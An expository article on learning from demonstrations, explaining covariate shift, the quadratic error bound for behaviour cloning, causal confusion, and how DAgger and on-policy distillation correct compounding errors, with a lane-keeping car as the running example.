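# On-policy and off-policy learning from demonstrations: how running one's own policy corrects drift

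## What separates on-policy from off-policy learning from demonstrations?

Learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, is a form of machine learning in which a program acquires a skill by copying an expert. The expert may be a person driving a car, a hand-written controller or a larger AI model. Engineers use it when showing a task is easier than writing a formula that scores it; *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives robotic grasping as an example. Off-policy methods train the learner on situations that the expert got into, while on-policy methods train it on situations that the learner gets into when it acts for itself. The choice matters because a competent expert rarely gets into trouble, so its demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover.

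### A car that keeps its lane

Suppose a car has to stay in its lane for one minute, and its computer sets the steering wheel ten times a second. The *state* is the information the computer has at one of those moments, such as the camera image and the speed. The *action* is the steering angle it picks. A *policy*, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A *rollout* is one complete run, including all its states and actions, and the *horizon* $T$ is the number of steps in it, here 600. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains these standard terms from scratch. To judge the driving, we give each step a *cost* of 1 if a wheel is over the line and 0 if not, so the total lies between 0 and 600. Much of the literature uses rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed.

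The probability of a particular rollout is a product of three kinds of factor:

$$p(\text{rollout} \mid \pi) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The road and the physics of the car fix $p(s_0)$, the chance of each starting state, and $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the chance of each next state. Training can change only the policy, $\pi$. But a different action leads to a different next state, so changing $\pi$ also changes which states come up later. A policy's *state distribution*, $d_\pi$, is how often each state occurs when that policy drives. A good driver is usually near the middle of the lane with the car pointing straight ahead, while a slightly worse driver on the same road spends more time near the line, at odd angles.

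*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to copy the good driver. We record the driver for a few hours, split the recording into pairs of state and action, and fit a policy that predicts the action from the state. This is ordinary supervised learning, and the car need not move during the fitting. When the policy chooses among separate actions, the usual loss on each pair is $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, which is small when the policy gives the expert's action a high probability. For a steering angle, the loss is typically the squared difference between the predicted angle and the driver's.

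What behaviour cloning minimises is the disagreement with the expert, averaged over the expert's states. What the passengers care about is how the car does on the states it reaches by itself. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, a paper on robot learning, split the disagreement on the learner's own rollouts into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[J]}_{\text{in use}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[J]}_{\text{in training}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[J] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[J]}_{\text{covariate shift}}$$

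$J$ is the disagreement summed along one rollout, and the subscript shows which policy is driving. Supervised learning measures and reduces the training term, but the *covariate shift*, the part due to the difference between the states seen in training and those met in use, can't be measured from the recording. One error leads to states where further errors are more likely, so small errors can grow over a long drive. Laskey and colleagues recount that one of the earliest self-driving cars, Dean Pomerleau's, would steer towards the edge of the road and fail to come back.

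The obvious remedy is to average over the learner's states from the start, but there are two obstacles. Each update to the policy changes the states it reaches, so the average changes during training. A recording of the expert also doesn't show what the expert would have done in states the expert never visited.

### Demonstrations, an environment, and an expert to ask

Whether a method can get around these obstacles depends on which of three resources it has. *Recorded demonstrations* are a fixed set of the expert's rollouts. An *environment* is a place where the learner can act and see what happens next, such as a test track, a simulator or a game. A *queryable expert* can say what it would do in any state the learner reaches, including bad ones. The last two are different resources, though people often conflate them. A simulator can run all night, but a human driver gets tired of labeling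 thousands of awkward camera images with the correct steering angle.

| Method | Recorded demonstrations | Environment | Expert to ask | Reward | Whose states it trains on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | yes | no | no | no | the expert's |
| DAgger | usually, to start | yes | yes | no | the learner's, added to the expert's |
| Adversarial imitation | yes | yes | no | no | the learner's, compared with the expert's |
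| Reinforcement learning | no | yes | no | yes | the learner's |

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) runs the learner's policy, has the expert label the states it visits, adds them to the data and retrains. Adversarial imitation trains a policy until a second model cannot distinguish its rollouts from the expert's; the best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Reinforcement learning uses no expert and improves the policy by trial and error against a reward. The table shows each method in its simplest form, but hybrids exist for almost every combination. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) lists some related settings. In one family, the learner observes how valuable each action would be if the expert acted from then on. In another, which the paper calls "RL with expert advice", the learner has access to the environment, the expert's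 answers and the rewards.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, sort imitation algorithms by the same kinds of access, and their derivation shows exactly what changes with the choice of states. Let $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$ be the total cost from state $s$ to the end of the run if the car takes action $a$ now and policy $\pi$ drives from then on. Let $Q^{\pi}(s, \pi')$ be its average when policy $\pi'$ picks that one action. With $\pi$ for the learner, $\pi_E$ for the expert and $C$ for expected total cost (they use rewards, so the signs differ), the learner's extra cost is equal to both of these:

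$$C(\pi) - C(\pi_E) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \text{learner}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ Q^{\pi_E}(s_t, \pi) - Q^{\pi_E}(s_t, \pi_E) \right]$$

$$C(\pi) - C(\pi_E) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \text{expert}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ Q^{\pi}(s_t, \pi) - Q^{\pi}(s_t, \pi_E) \right]$$

The superscripts show who acts after a wrong action. The upper formula uses the learner's states and counts the harm a wrong action does if the expert takes over afterwards, while the lower formula uses the expert's states and counts the harm if the learner continues. Steering slightly towards the line does little harm if a good driver then takes over, but it may do a lot if the driver who made the mistake keeps driving. Recorded demonstrations are enough to sample the states in the lower formula, but the harm at those states depends on all the learner's later mistakes. The harm in the upper formula is more limited, provided the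 expert can recover, but estimating it requires both an environment and an expert to ask.

Swamy and colleagues also define a class of methods that compare the learner's whole rollouts with the expert's. These methods need access to an environment but don't need to query the expert. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) gives an example of each class: behaviour cloning is off-policy, DAgger queries the expert, and GAIL compares rollouts.

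### Text as a sequence of decisions

All of this applies to language models as well as to driving. A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and each token is a decision. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a small example in which the state is "The color of the sky", the model picks "is", and the next state is "The color of the sky is". The horizon $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the rest of the correspondence. Transitions are deterministic, since adding a token to a text can have only one result. The run stops when the model produces a special end token, and any reward for the whole response arrives at that last step.

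For a language model, a demonstration is a reference text. Training the model to predict each next token of that text is behaviour cloning, as *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states explicitly. During training, the model makes every prediction from text someone else wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) puts two common training losses next to each other, and they turn out to be surprisingly close relatives. Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example responses, uses

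$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,\,a^*) \sim \text{dataset}} \left[ \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s) \right]$$

while the basic form of reinforcement learning raises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,\,a) \sim \pi_\theta} \left[ \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \hat{A} \right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Both contain the log-probability of a token. In fine-tuning the text and the token come from the dataset, and every token counts as correct. In reinforcement learning the model wrote both, so there has to be some judgement of whether the token was any good. That is $\hat{A}$, the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the token was than the model's average choice at that point.

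Generating text differs from driving a car in two ways. First, practice is easier. The environment for plain text only appends each new token, so a model needs only computation to practise on its own outputs, and no one gets hurt. This is not true of software agents, whose state also includes what their tools return and what they have in memory, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) notes. Second, an expert is often available. The person who wrote a reference answer usually can't be consulted, but a stronger model can give its probabilities for the next token after any text, including a bad start by a weaker model. The stronger model is usually called the *teacher* and the weaker one the *student*, and the transfer from teacher to student is called *distillation*.

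*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines both forms of distillation. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes complete responses to a batch of prompts and the student learns to predict them, sometimes along with the teacher's full probabilities at each position. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and receives the teacher's log-probability for each token it chose. Song and Zheng give the example of a student that takes a wrong step in the middle of a mathematical solution. The teacher's own solution never included that step, so it doesn't show how to continue from it. Querying the teacher at that point might help, but they also warn that a capable teacher can mislead when it has to continue from a mistake.

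*On-Policy Distillation*, from the language model company Thinking Machines, also distinguishes methods by how much feedback they give. Supervised fine-tuning is off-policy with dense feedback, meaning a signal for every token. Reinforcement learning is on-policy with sparse feedback, often a single score for a whole response. On-policy distillation is on-policy with dense feedback. The company credits DAgger as an inspiration, and both methods run the learner, get the expert's feedback on the states it reached, and update the learner.

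### Two meanings of "off-policy"

In reinforcement learning, "off-policy" has a slightly different meaning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it as an umbrella term for algorithms that can use data collected by any policy other than the current one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions two possible sources of such data, a human demonstrator and an earlier version of the learner, whose past steps are stored for reuse in a *replay buffer*. Off-policy algorithms can therefore reuse old data, but an average over another policy's behaviour is the wrong average for the policy being trained. A standard correction weights each sample by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action.

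In learning from demonstrations the question is whose states the training loss averages over. Song and Zheng give a general form that makes this easy to see (without their optional weights on states):

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\mu} \left[ D\big( q(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s) \big) \right]$$

Here $q$ is the expert's distribution over actions, $D$ measures how far the learner's distribution is from it, and $\mu$ is the policy that produced the states. The loss is off-policy when $\mu$ is the expert and on-policy when $\mu$ is the learner. The expression inside the brackets can be the same in both cases.

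Both usages class behaviour cloning as off-policy, because the expert's policy is not the learner's. They differ on old data. DAgger keeps the states from all its earlier rounds, so much of its dataset comes from policies that have since been replaced, and a strict reinforcement-learning reader could fairly object to calling it "on-policy". Imitation learning researchers use the word anyway, because the learner's behaviour led to those states. Song and Zheng use the stricter definition. They class an earlier student's response as off-policy for the current student, even if the teacher scores it again, because rescoring updates the feedback but not the states.

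The terms "offline" and "online" can also be confusing. *Offline* describes learning from a fixed dataset, whoever produced it. Foster and colleagues use *online* for a learner that has an environment and can query an expert, which Viano and colleagues call "interactive". In *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022), *online* means that the learner has demonstrations and an environment but no expert to query. Checking what access a method assumes is therefore safer than relying on the label.

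Some adversarial methods combine features of on-policy and off-policy learning. GAIL discards its rollouts after each update. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, report that on most tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, GAIL needs as few as 200 recorded expert steps from four demonstrations but may need up to 25 million steps of its own in the environment. Their method also acts in the environment, but it keeps the learner's past steps in a replay buffer and trains on those, which cut the number of environment steps by a factor of ten on average. The buffer holds steps from every policy the learner has had since training began, so the method brings that mixture closer to the expert, not the latest policy alone. Probability ratios could correct for this, but Kostrikov and colleagues left them out because they are hard to estimate and may make training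 noisy, and found that the method worked well without them. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) objects that, without the correction, nothing guarantees success if the buffer's states are far from those of the current policy. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) goes further and treats interaction with the environment as optional.

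## Why do small errors grow when a copied policy runs by itself?

Dean Pomerleau anticipated this problem in the 1980s. His neural network, ALVINN, used a coarse camera image and readings from a laser range finder to choose one of 45 steering directions. Pomerleau reported in *ALVINN* in 1989 that it could drive a converted van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus. It had learned from 1,200 artificial pictures showing the road at many positions and angles, so its training included views from a badly placed van. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on a person's driving, but warned that examples of accurate driving wouldn't be enough. The network would also need to see how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

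*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the later version, which learned from about five minutes of a person driving. The person kept to the centre of the road, so the camera recorded no examples of recovery, and Pomerleau used software to create some. It shifted each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to suit each new position. Trained this way, the network drove the van at up to 20 miles per hour. In both papers, Pomerleau designs against the drift to the road's edge that Laskey and colleagues recount, but he doesn't report that it happened.

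Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a policy that steers a racing car in a video game from screen images. It was fitted by linear regression to a human player's driving, and it failed three or four times a lap. The cause is covariate shift. When the policy steers wrongly, it changes the next image it has to deal with, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph has no effect on the next. The failures weren't due to using a linear policy, because a different training method later produced one that was good enough for the task. They weren't due to overfitting either, because the errors on recordings held back from training were close to the errors on the training data, and collecting more data didn't help.

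### The quadratic bound

How bad can this get? Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate *on the expert's states*, meaning the probability, averaged over the $T$ steps of the expert's rollouts, that the learner would choose a different action from the expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound that grows with the square of the horizon. With $C$ for expected total cost, as before, it is

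$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

If each error affected only the step where it occurred, the total extra loss would be only $T\varepsilon$. The second factor of $T$ arises because errors lead to other errors.

The proof is short. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, give a version that sorts runs into good ones and bad ones. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, it goes roughly like this:

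1. Let the expert drive, and at each step also compute the action that the learner would have chosen. At step $t$ the two differ with some probability $\varepsilon_t$. These probabilities average to $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $T\varepsilon$.
2. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So at most a fraction $T\varepsilon$ of the runs contain any disagreement at all.
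3. Now let the learner drive, with the same starting states and the same luck. In a run without disagreements it does exactly what the expert did, and the cost is the same.
4. In the other runs, we know nothing about what happens after the first disagreement. At worst the learner pays 1 at every step where the expert would have paid 0, which is $T$ in total. These runs therefore add at most $T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon$.

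Swamy and colleagues' second formula, which averages over the expert's states, gives the same bound. A wrong action can do at most $T$ of harm if the learner continues from there, and the probabilities of a wrong action add up to $T\varepsilon$, so the expected harm is at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) states the theorem with $\varepsilon$ as the error rate on the expert's states. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates it with the error rate on the learner's own states, which looks like a slip. The restated version is also true, but it is no use for judging a policy from recordings alone.

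Step 3 fails for an expert that varies its behaviour. Suppose the expert passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A learner that always passes on the left disagrees with the expert in half of all cases, yet drives just as well. Syed and Schapire allow for such experts but get a weaker guarantee. For a learner that doesn't randomise, the extra cost is at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,T^2$, so halving the bound requires cutting the error rate to a quarter. If the expert is within $\Delta$ of the best possible policy, they can replace the bound with $4\varepsilon T^3 + \Delta$, whose first term is proportional to $\varepsilon$ again but has another factor of $T$.

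### A lane and a cliff

Consider the car from the previous section, which sets its steering ten times a second. Suppose that while it is in the lane it steers out of it with probability 0.001 per step, and that it has never seen how to return, so once out it stays out. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and that error costs all the remaining steps, counting its own. The expected number of steps outside the lane is

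$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}\,(T-t+1)$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this sum to explain the quadratic growth informally. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it gives the following:

| Steps in the drive | If each error cost one step | If the car never returns | The bound, $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10 seconds) | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
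| 600 (1 minute) | 0.6 | 149 | 360 |
| 1,000 (100 seconds) | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

A policy that matches the driver's actions 99.9% of the time spends over a third of a 100-second drive outside the lane. Lengthening the drive tenfold, from 100 steps to 1,000, multiplies the time outside the lane by about 75.

On the short drive, the car spends about half as many steps outside the lane as the bound allows, because the first error, if there is one, comes on average halfway through. The total grows by a factor of 75 rather than 100 because growth slows once an error becomes likely, at around $1/\varepsilon$ steps. After that, the car is nearly always outside the lane already, so each extra step adds about one step to the total. On a drive of 10,000 steps, it would spend about 90% of the time outside the lane. The total can never exceed $T$, so Rajaraman and colleagues write the limit as the smaller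 of $T$ and $T^2\varepsilon$.

If the grass beside the road were a cliff, the car would leave the lane just as often and still never return, so every number in the table would stay the same. On the grass, the car stays out only because it never learned to steer back, which a competent driver could do almost at once. No driver could recover after going over the cliff. The *recovery cost*, defined in the next section as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, is therefore small on the grass and close to $T$ at the cliff. Teaching the car to recover could bring the grass figures down towards the column where each error counts for one step. At the cliff, the car can do better only by making fewer errors near the edge.

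Swamy and colleagues use two small problems to illustrate these cases. In LOOP, the aim is to spend time in state $s_1$. The learner can stray into state $s_2$, for which it has no demonstrations, and keep making errors there until the run ends. An expert that always heads for $s_1$ would recover in one step. In CLIFF, one wrong action leads to a state that no policy can leave.

### A worst case

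CLIFF also shows that nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. The car in the table spread its errors evenly over time, but $\varepsilon$ is an average, so the theorem allows all the errors to fall on one step. Swamy and colleagues put them on the first. A learner that goes wrong there with probability $T\varepsilon$, and nowhere else, still has an average error rate of $\varepsilon$. If it goes wrong, it loses all $T$ steps, so its expected cost is $T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, that means a 10% chance of losing all 100 steps, or 10 steps on average, which matches the last column of the table. Ross and Bagnell's own example has the same structure. Ross and colleagues report that the cloned policy's cost in that example is $(1 - \varepsilon T)\,C(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon$, because with probability $\varepsilon T$ the policy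 loses all $T$ steps, and otherwise it does as well as the expert.

An older example, by Kääriäinen in 2006, needs no trap at all. A program learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the previous *correct* item, with error rate $\varepsilon$, and then has to generate a sequence from its own previous outputs. Ross and colleagues give the expected number of mistakes in $T$ items as

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

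This formula fits, for instance, a program that writes a string of zeros and ones in which each digit should repeat the one before. After one slip, the program repeats the wrong digit until a second slip corrects it. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it writes on average 4.7 wrong digits in 100 and 284 in 1,000. The first figure is close to the lane's 4.9, while the second is lower than the lane's because mistakes sometimes cancel. In a very long string, about half the digits are wrong.

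None of this can be used to predict what a cloned policy will do on a given task. Step 4 of the proof assumes total failure after the first disagreement, which is too pessimistic for many tasks. The expert may wander enough for its recordings to include some recoveries, the learner may generalise sensibly to a view it hasn't seen, and some disagreements don't matter. Bagnell advises reading $T$ as an *effective* horizon, which reflects how long any one mistake can go on doing damage. If a tow truck put the car back in its lane after 20 steps, the 1,000-step drive would on average contain at most one departure and lose at most 20 steps, not 368.

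The tight examples are also weaker evidence against behaviour cloning than they seem. They show that *some* policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ does this badly, but not that cloning would ever produce that policy. It wouldn't in Ross and Bagnell's example, where, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, cloning matches the expert exactly after a single demonstration.

They then prove a stronger result that doesn't depend on picking a bad policy by hand. For any learning method trained on $N$ rollouts, there is a problem with a finite number of states, $|\mathcal{S}|$, on which the method's expected extra cost is at least of the order of $|\mathcal{S}|T^2/N$. This holds even if the learner may act in the environment during those $N$ rollouts and ask the expert about the states it reaches. Some states don't come up in training, so the learner doesn't know what the expert would do there or where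 each action leads. If one of the possible actions leads somewhere bad with no way back, a wrong guess can ruin the rest of the run. Behaviour cloning matches this lower bound when the expert is deterministic, because its error rate is roughly $|\mathcal{S}|/N$ and the quadratic bound multiplies that by $T^2$.

So quadratic growth isn't just a defect of one algorithm. But the lower bound applies to problems designed to be as hard as possible for the learner, and under some conditions recorded demonstrations avoid quadratic growth altogether. The bound is also poorly suited to continuous actions. It counts exact agreement between actions, and a predicted steering angle almost never equals the driver's to the last decimal, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound is uninformative. With such actions, small deviations can even grow exponentially.

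### Copying the previous action

Errors can also compound when a policy's input includes information about its own recent actions. In the lane example, a wrong action changes the policy's next input by moving the car. But engineers often also give a policy its recent actions as an input, or a stack of recent images from which it can infer them. They do this because one image doesn't show how fast a pedestrian is walking, and because a policy with no access to its last action may switch between actions ten times a second. Spencer and colleagues note that some dependence on past actions is often essential for smooth control.

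Small errors can grow because the last action is a very good predictor of the next one. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. The human driver looks at the light and any pedestrians, and perhaps considers what the car is already doing. But in the recordings, braking nearly always follows braking, so the learner comes to rely on its previous action. If it brakes once by mistake, that action becomes an input to its next decision, and it keeps braking. They cite several self-driving projects, starting in 2006, that had similar problems with steering, braking or acceleration.

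Suppose a driver switches between the brake and the throttle four times in a one-minute recording of 600 steps. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong at those four steps and right at the other 596, so it agrees with the driver 99.3% of the time. On the road it would repeat its own first action forever, and if that action were the throttle, it would drive through every red light. The quadratic bound gives $600^2 \times 4/600 = 2{,}400$, which is no help because it is four times the number of steps in the run. Adding an input such as the previous action can therefore improve a policy's score on held-out recordings while making the policy worse in use.

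Pomerleau encountered a small version of this problem in 1989. One output of his ALVINN network indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and the previous value of that output was fed back as an input. Because the value rarely changes from one image to the next, the network could have scored well by copying it instead of using the image. To prevent this, Pomerleau set that input to random values early in training and used the real values only after the network had learned to determine relative brightness from the image.

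Researchers disagree about what to call the problem, and this affects how they try to solve it. De Haan and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, call it "causal misidentification". The driver brakes because of the light, but the clone mistakes something that merely goes along with braking for its cause. On this view, the task is to find which inputs influence the expert and ignore the rest. They train a policy that can run on any subset of the inputs, then use targeted experiments, in the environment or with the expert's help, to find the right subset. They saw the problem in natural imitation tasks but tested the solution only in simpler synthetic ones.

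Spencer and colleagues think the causal language is a mistake. In statistics, a *confounder* is a common cause that produces a misleading association between two other things, but only if it goes unrecorded or the analysis leaves it out. In the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the supposed confounder was the previous state and action, and the learner could see both. With everything visible, unlimited data and every kind of state represented, behaviour cloning would learn the right policy. So Spencer and colleagues attribute the failure to covariate shift, made worse by too little data or by a model too limited to represent the expert. The few errors such a policy makes are concentrated in the moments that matter, such as the four switches in the example above. They concede that if the expert reacts to something the recordings leave out, de Haan and colleagues are right, and even unlimited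 data won't correct the cloned policy.

Spencer and colleagues are more convincing on the definition of a confounder. In the brake-and-throttle example, the data favours the correct policy, which would be right at all 600 steps rather than 596. But that margin is under one per cent of the training examples, so a learner with little data or a limited model can easily miss it. Their appeal to unlimited data is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it requires recordings of every kind of state. A careful driver almost never brakes for no reason on an empty road, so even a very long recording may not show how to stop braking there.

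Researchers still use the causal description despite the criticism, partly because it suggests simple remedies. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats copying the previous action as a specific, widespread form of causal confusion. Because the signal causing the trouble is known in advance, its method is simpler than a search over all the inputs and trains from recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead choose the state in which the system starts and use what follows to decide which inputs to hide from the policy. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert. This guarantee matters because a method can hide too much. A driver's last action, for example, is sometimes a legitimate reason for the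 next one. They tested the method on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a jointed arm to a target.

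## How do an expert's corrections on the learner's own states stop the growth?

Swamy and colleagues' two formulas for the learner's extra cost, one over the learner's states and one over the expert's, are forms of the *performance difference lemma*, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. Much of the theory of on-policy imitation uses this lemma. It is an exact equation rather than a bound, and it shows what an expert's corrections can achieve and where they can't help.

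### What an error costs if the expert takes over

The proof changes drivers partway through the run. Suppose the learner drives the first $k$ steps and the expert drives the rest, and let $C_k$ be the expected total cost. Then $C_0$ is the expert's cost and $C_T$ is the learner's, so

$$C(\pi) - C(\pi_E) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( C_t - C_{t-1} \right)$$

Each term compares two kinds of run. In both of them the learner drives up to step $t$ and the expert drives after it, and the only difference is who picks the action at step $t$ itself. The term is therefore the harm that the learner's action does at that step if the expert takes over straight afterwards:

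$$C_t - C_{t-1} = \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \text{learner}} \left[ Q^{\pi_E}(s_t, \pi) - Q^{\pi_E}(s_t, \pi_E) \right]$$

Adding up these terms gives the formula over the learner's states. If the expert drives first and the learner finishes, the same argument gives the formula over the expert's states.

In the formula over the learner's states, the price of an error is low whenever the expert can repair it. The *recovery cost*, $\mu$, is the highest such price:

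$$\mu = \max_{s,\,a} \left[ Q^{\pi_E}(s, a) - Q^{\pi_E}(s, \pi_E) \right]$$

The maximum is over all actions and all the states that the learner can reach. Now let $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ be the learner's error rate on its *own* states, meaning the probability, averaged over the steps of its own rollouts, that it picks a different action from the expert. An action that matches the expert's does no harm, and any other does at most $\mu$. So each step adds at most $\mu$ times the chance of an error at that step, and over the whole run

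$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + \mu T \varepsilon_{\text{own}}$$

Ross and colleagues proved this bound in 2011. If the error rate and recovery cost are fixed, the bound grows linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically.

In the example of the car with grass beside its lane, suppose a wrong action leads to at most five steps outside the lane if a good driver then takes over, so $\mu = 5$. If the car errs on 0.1% of the steps in its own drives, it spends at most $5 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 5$ steps of a 1,000-step drive outside the lane. The cloned car in the previous section spent 368 steps there, because its error rate was 0.1% only on the driver's states. On its own states the rate was about 37%, since it chose the wrong action at every step once it was outside the lane. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that a cloned car will stay in its lane, but it does give training a target: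 the learner should be about as accurate on its own states as cloning makes it on the expert's.

At the cliff, where $\mu$ is close to $T$, the bound returns to $T^2\varepsilon$ and corrections don't improve it. An expert could label the states at the bottom, but no action there changes the cost. Foster and colleagues note that their own guarantee for DAgger is no better than the one for behaviour cloning when $\mu = T$. The lower bound from Rajaraman and colleagues is consistent with this, since it holds even for learners that can query the expert. Corrections need not make matters worse, though. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that one variant of DAgger needs no more data than behaviour cloning even when mistakes can't be undone.

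Most tasks lie between the grass and the cliff. Ross and colleagues expect $\mu$ to stay small if the expert, after taking over, can get back within a few steps to roughly where it would have been without the mistake. Spencer and colleagues describe the opposite case as an environment with hard branches between high-reward and low-reward paths, where even perfect actions are useless after one early mistake. If the cost only counts disagreements with the expert, $\mu$ is never more than 1, because a wrong action adds one to the cost and an expert that takes over adds nothing. Writers who give DAgger's growth as $T\varepsilon$ usually have this cost in mind. It is a fair measure of imitation, but it counts a wrong action the same whether it leads to a clumsy turn or a crash.

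Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) object in *How to Guide Your Learner* that a small $\mu$ requires *every* wrong action to be nearly harmless, which is unrealistic where the risks are high. The objection is fair, but $\mu$ is a worst case, and the lemma only involves the actions the learner takes. Their method uses this by having the expert take control only at steps where the learner's action would do more harm than some threshold $p$. The extra cost is then at most $pT + \delta\varepsilon T^2$, where $\delta$ is the share of steps above the threshold, so the quadratic term is small if serious errors are rare.

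### DAgger step by step

DAgger lowers the error rate on the learner's own states by having the expert label them. For the car, it works as follows:

1. The driver drives for a while, and the computer fits a policy to the recording. This first round is behaviour cloning.
2. The new policy drives. At each step, with probability $\beta$, the car carries out the driver's action instead of the policy's.
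3. The driver gives the correct steering angle for every state the car visited, no matter who was in control at that moment.
4. The computer adds these pairs of state and action to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
5. It trains a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a set number of rounds. The engineers then test all the policies in the sequence and keep the best one.

If the first policy drifts towards the grass, the second round's data contains views of the grass labelled with the steering angles that lead away from it. If the second policy fails somewhere else, the third round's data covers that failure. A person or a program can provide the labels in step 3, although Spencer and colleagues point out that people find it hard to give good controls for a vehicle that doesn't respond to them.

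The mixing rate $\beta$ is optional. The first few policies have seen little data and may spend whole runs in states that a better policy would never visit, so a little help from the expert keeps the data relevant. Ross and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 in the first round. After that, it can drop to 0 at once or shrink by a constant factor each round, since their theory requires only that its average over all rounds tends to zero. Even a small $\beta$ helps a lot on a long run. If it halves each round, it is 0.2% by the tenth, but the expert will still intervene at least once in about 69% of 600-step runs. Lee, Laskey and others later preferred to leave mixing out of their analysis because setting $\beta$ to zero only improves the original bound.

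### Why the loop produces a good policy

Each policy trains on states that earlier policies reached, but it reaches different states as soon as it drives. In principle, this mismatch could recur forever, so it isn't obvious that the expert's corrections should work.

Ross and colleagues analyse it as a problem in *online learning*, the study of repeated decisions under changing losses. In each round a player commits to a policy and only then finds out which loss function applies. The losses may change arbitrarily from round to round, so nobody can expect the player to do well in absolute terms. The usual yardstick is *regret*, the gap between the player's average loss and that of the single policy that would have been best in hindsight. A method is *no-regret* if this gap shrinks to zero as the number of rounds, $N$, grows:

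$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi_i) - \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi) \le \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0$$

One such method is *follow the leader*, which in each round picks the policy with the lowest total loss over all rounds so far. DAgger is a follow-the-leader method because it trains each new policy on all the data collected so far.

The proof depends on how Ross and colleagues choose the losses. They let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be policy $\pi$'s disagreement with the expert on the states that policy $\pi_i$ reaches (leaving the mixing aside). Then $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is the loss of $\pi_i$ *on its own states*, which is the quantity that the $\mu T \varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ bound needs. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the loss of the best policy in hindsight, averaged over the states from all rounds. The inequality above now says that the policies' average loss on their own states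 is at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$. They can't all be worse than their average, so at least one policy in the sequence has a loss of at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$ on its own states. As long as the loss is never smaller than the error rate, that policy satisfies

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + \mu T (\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N)$$

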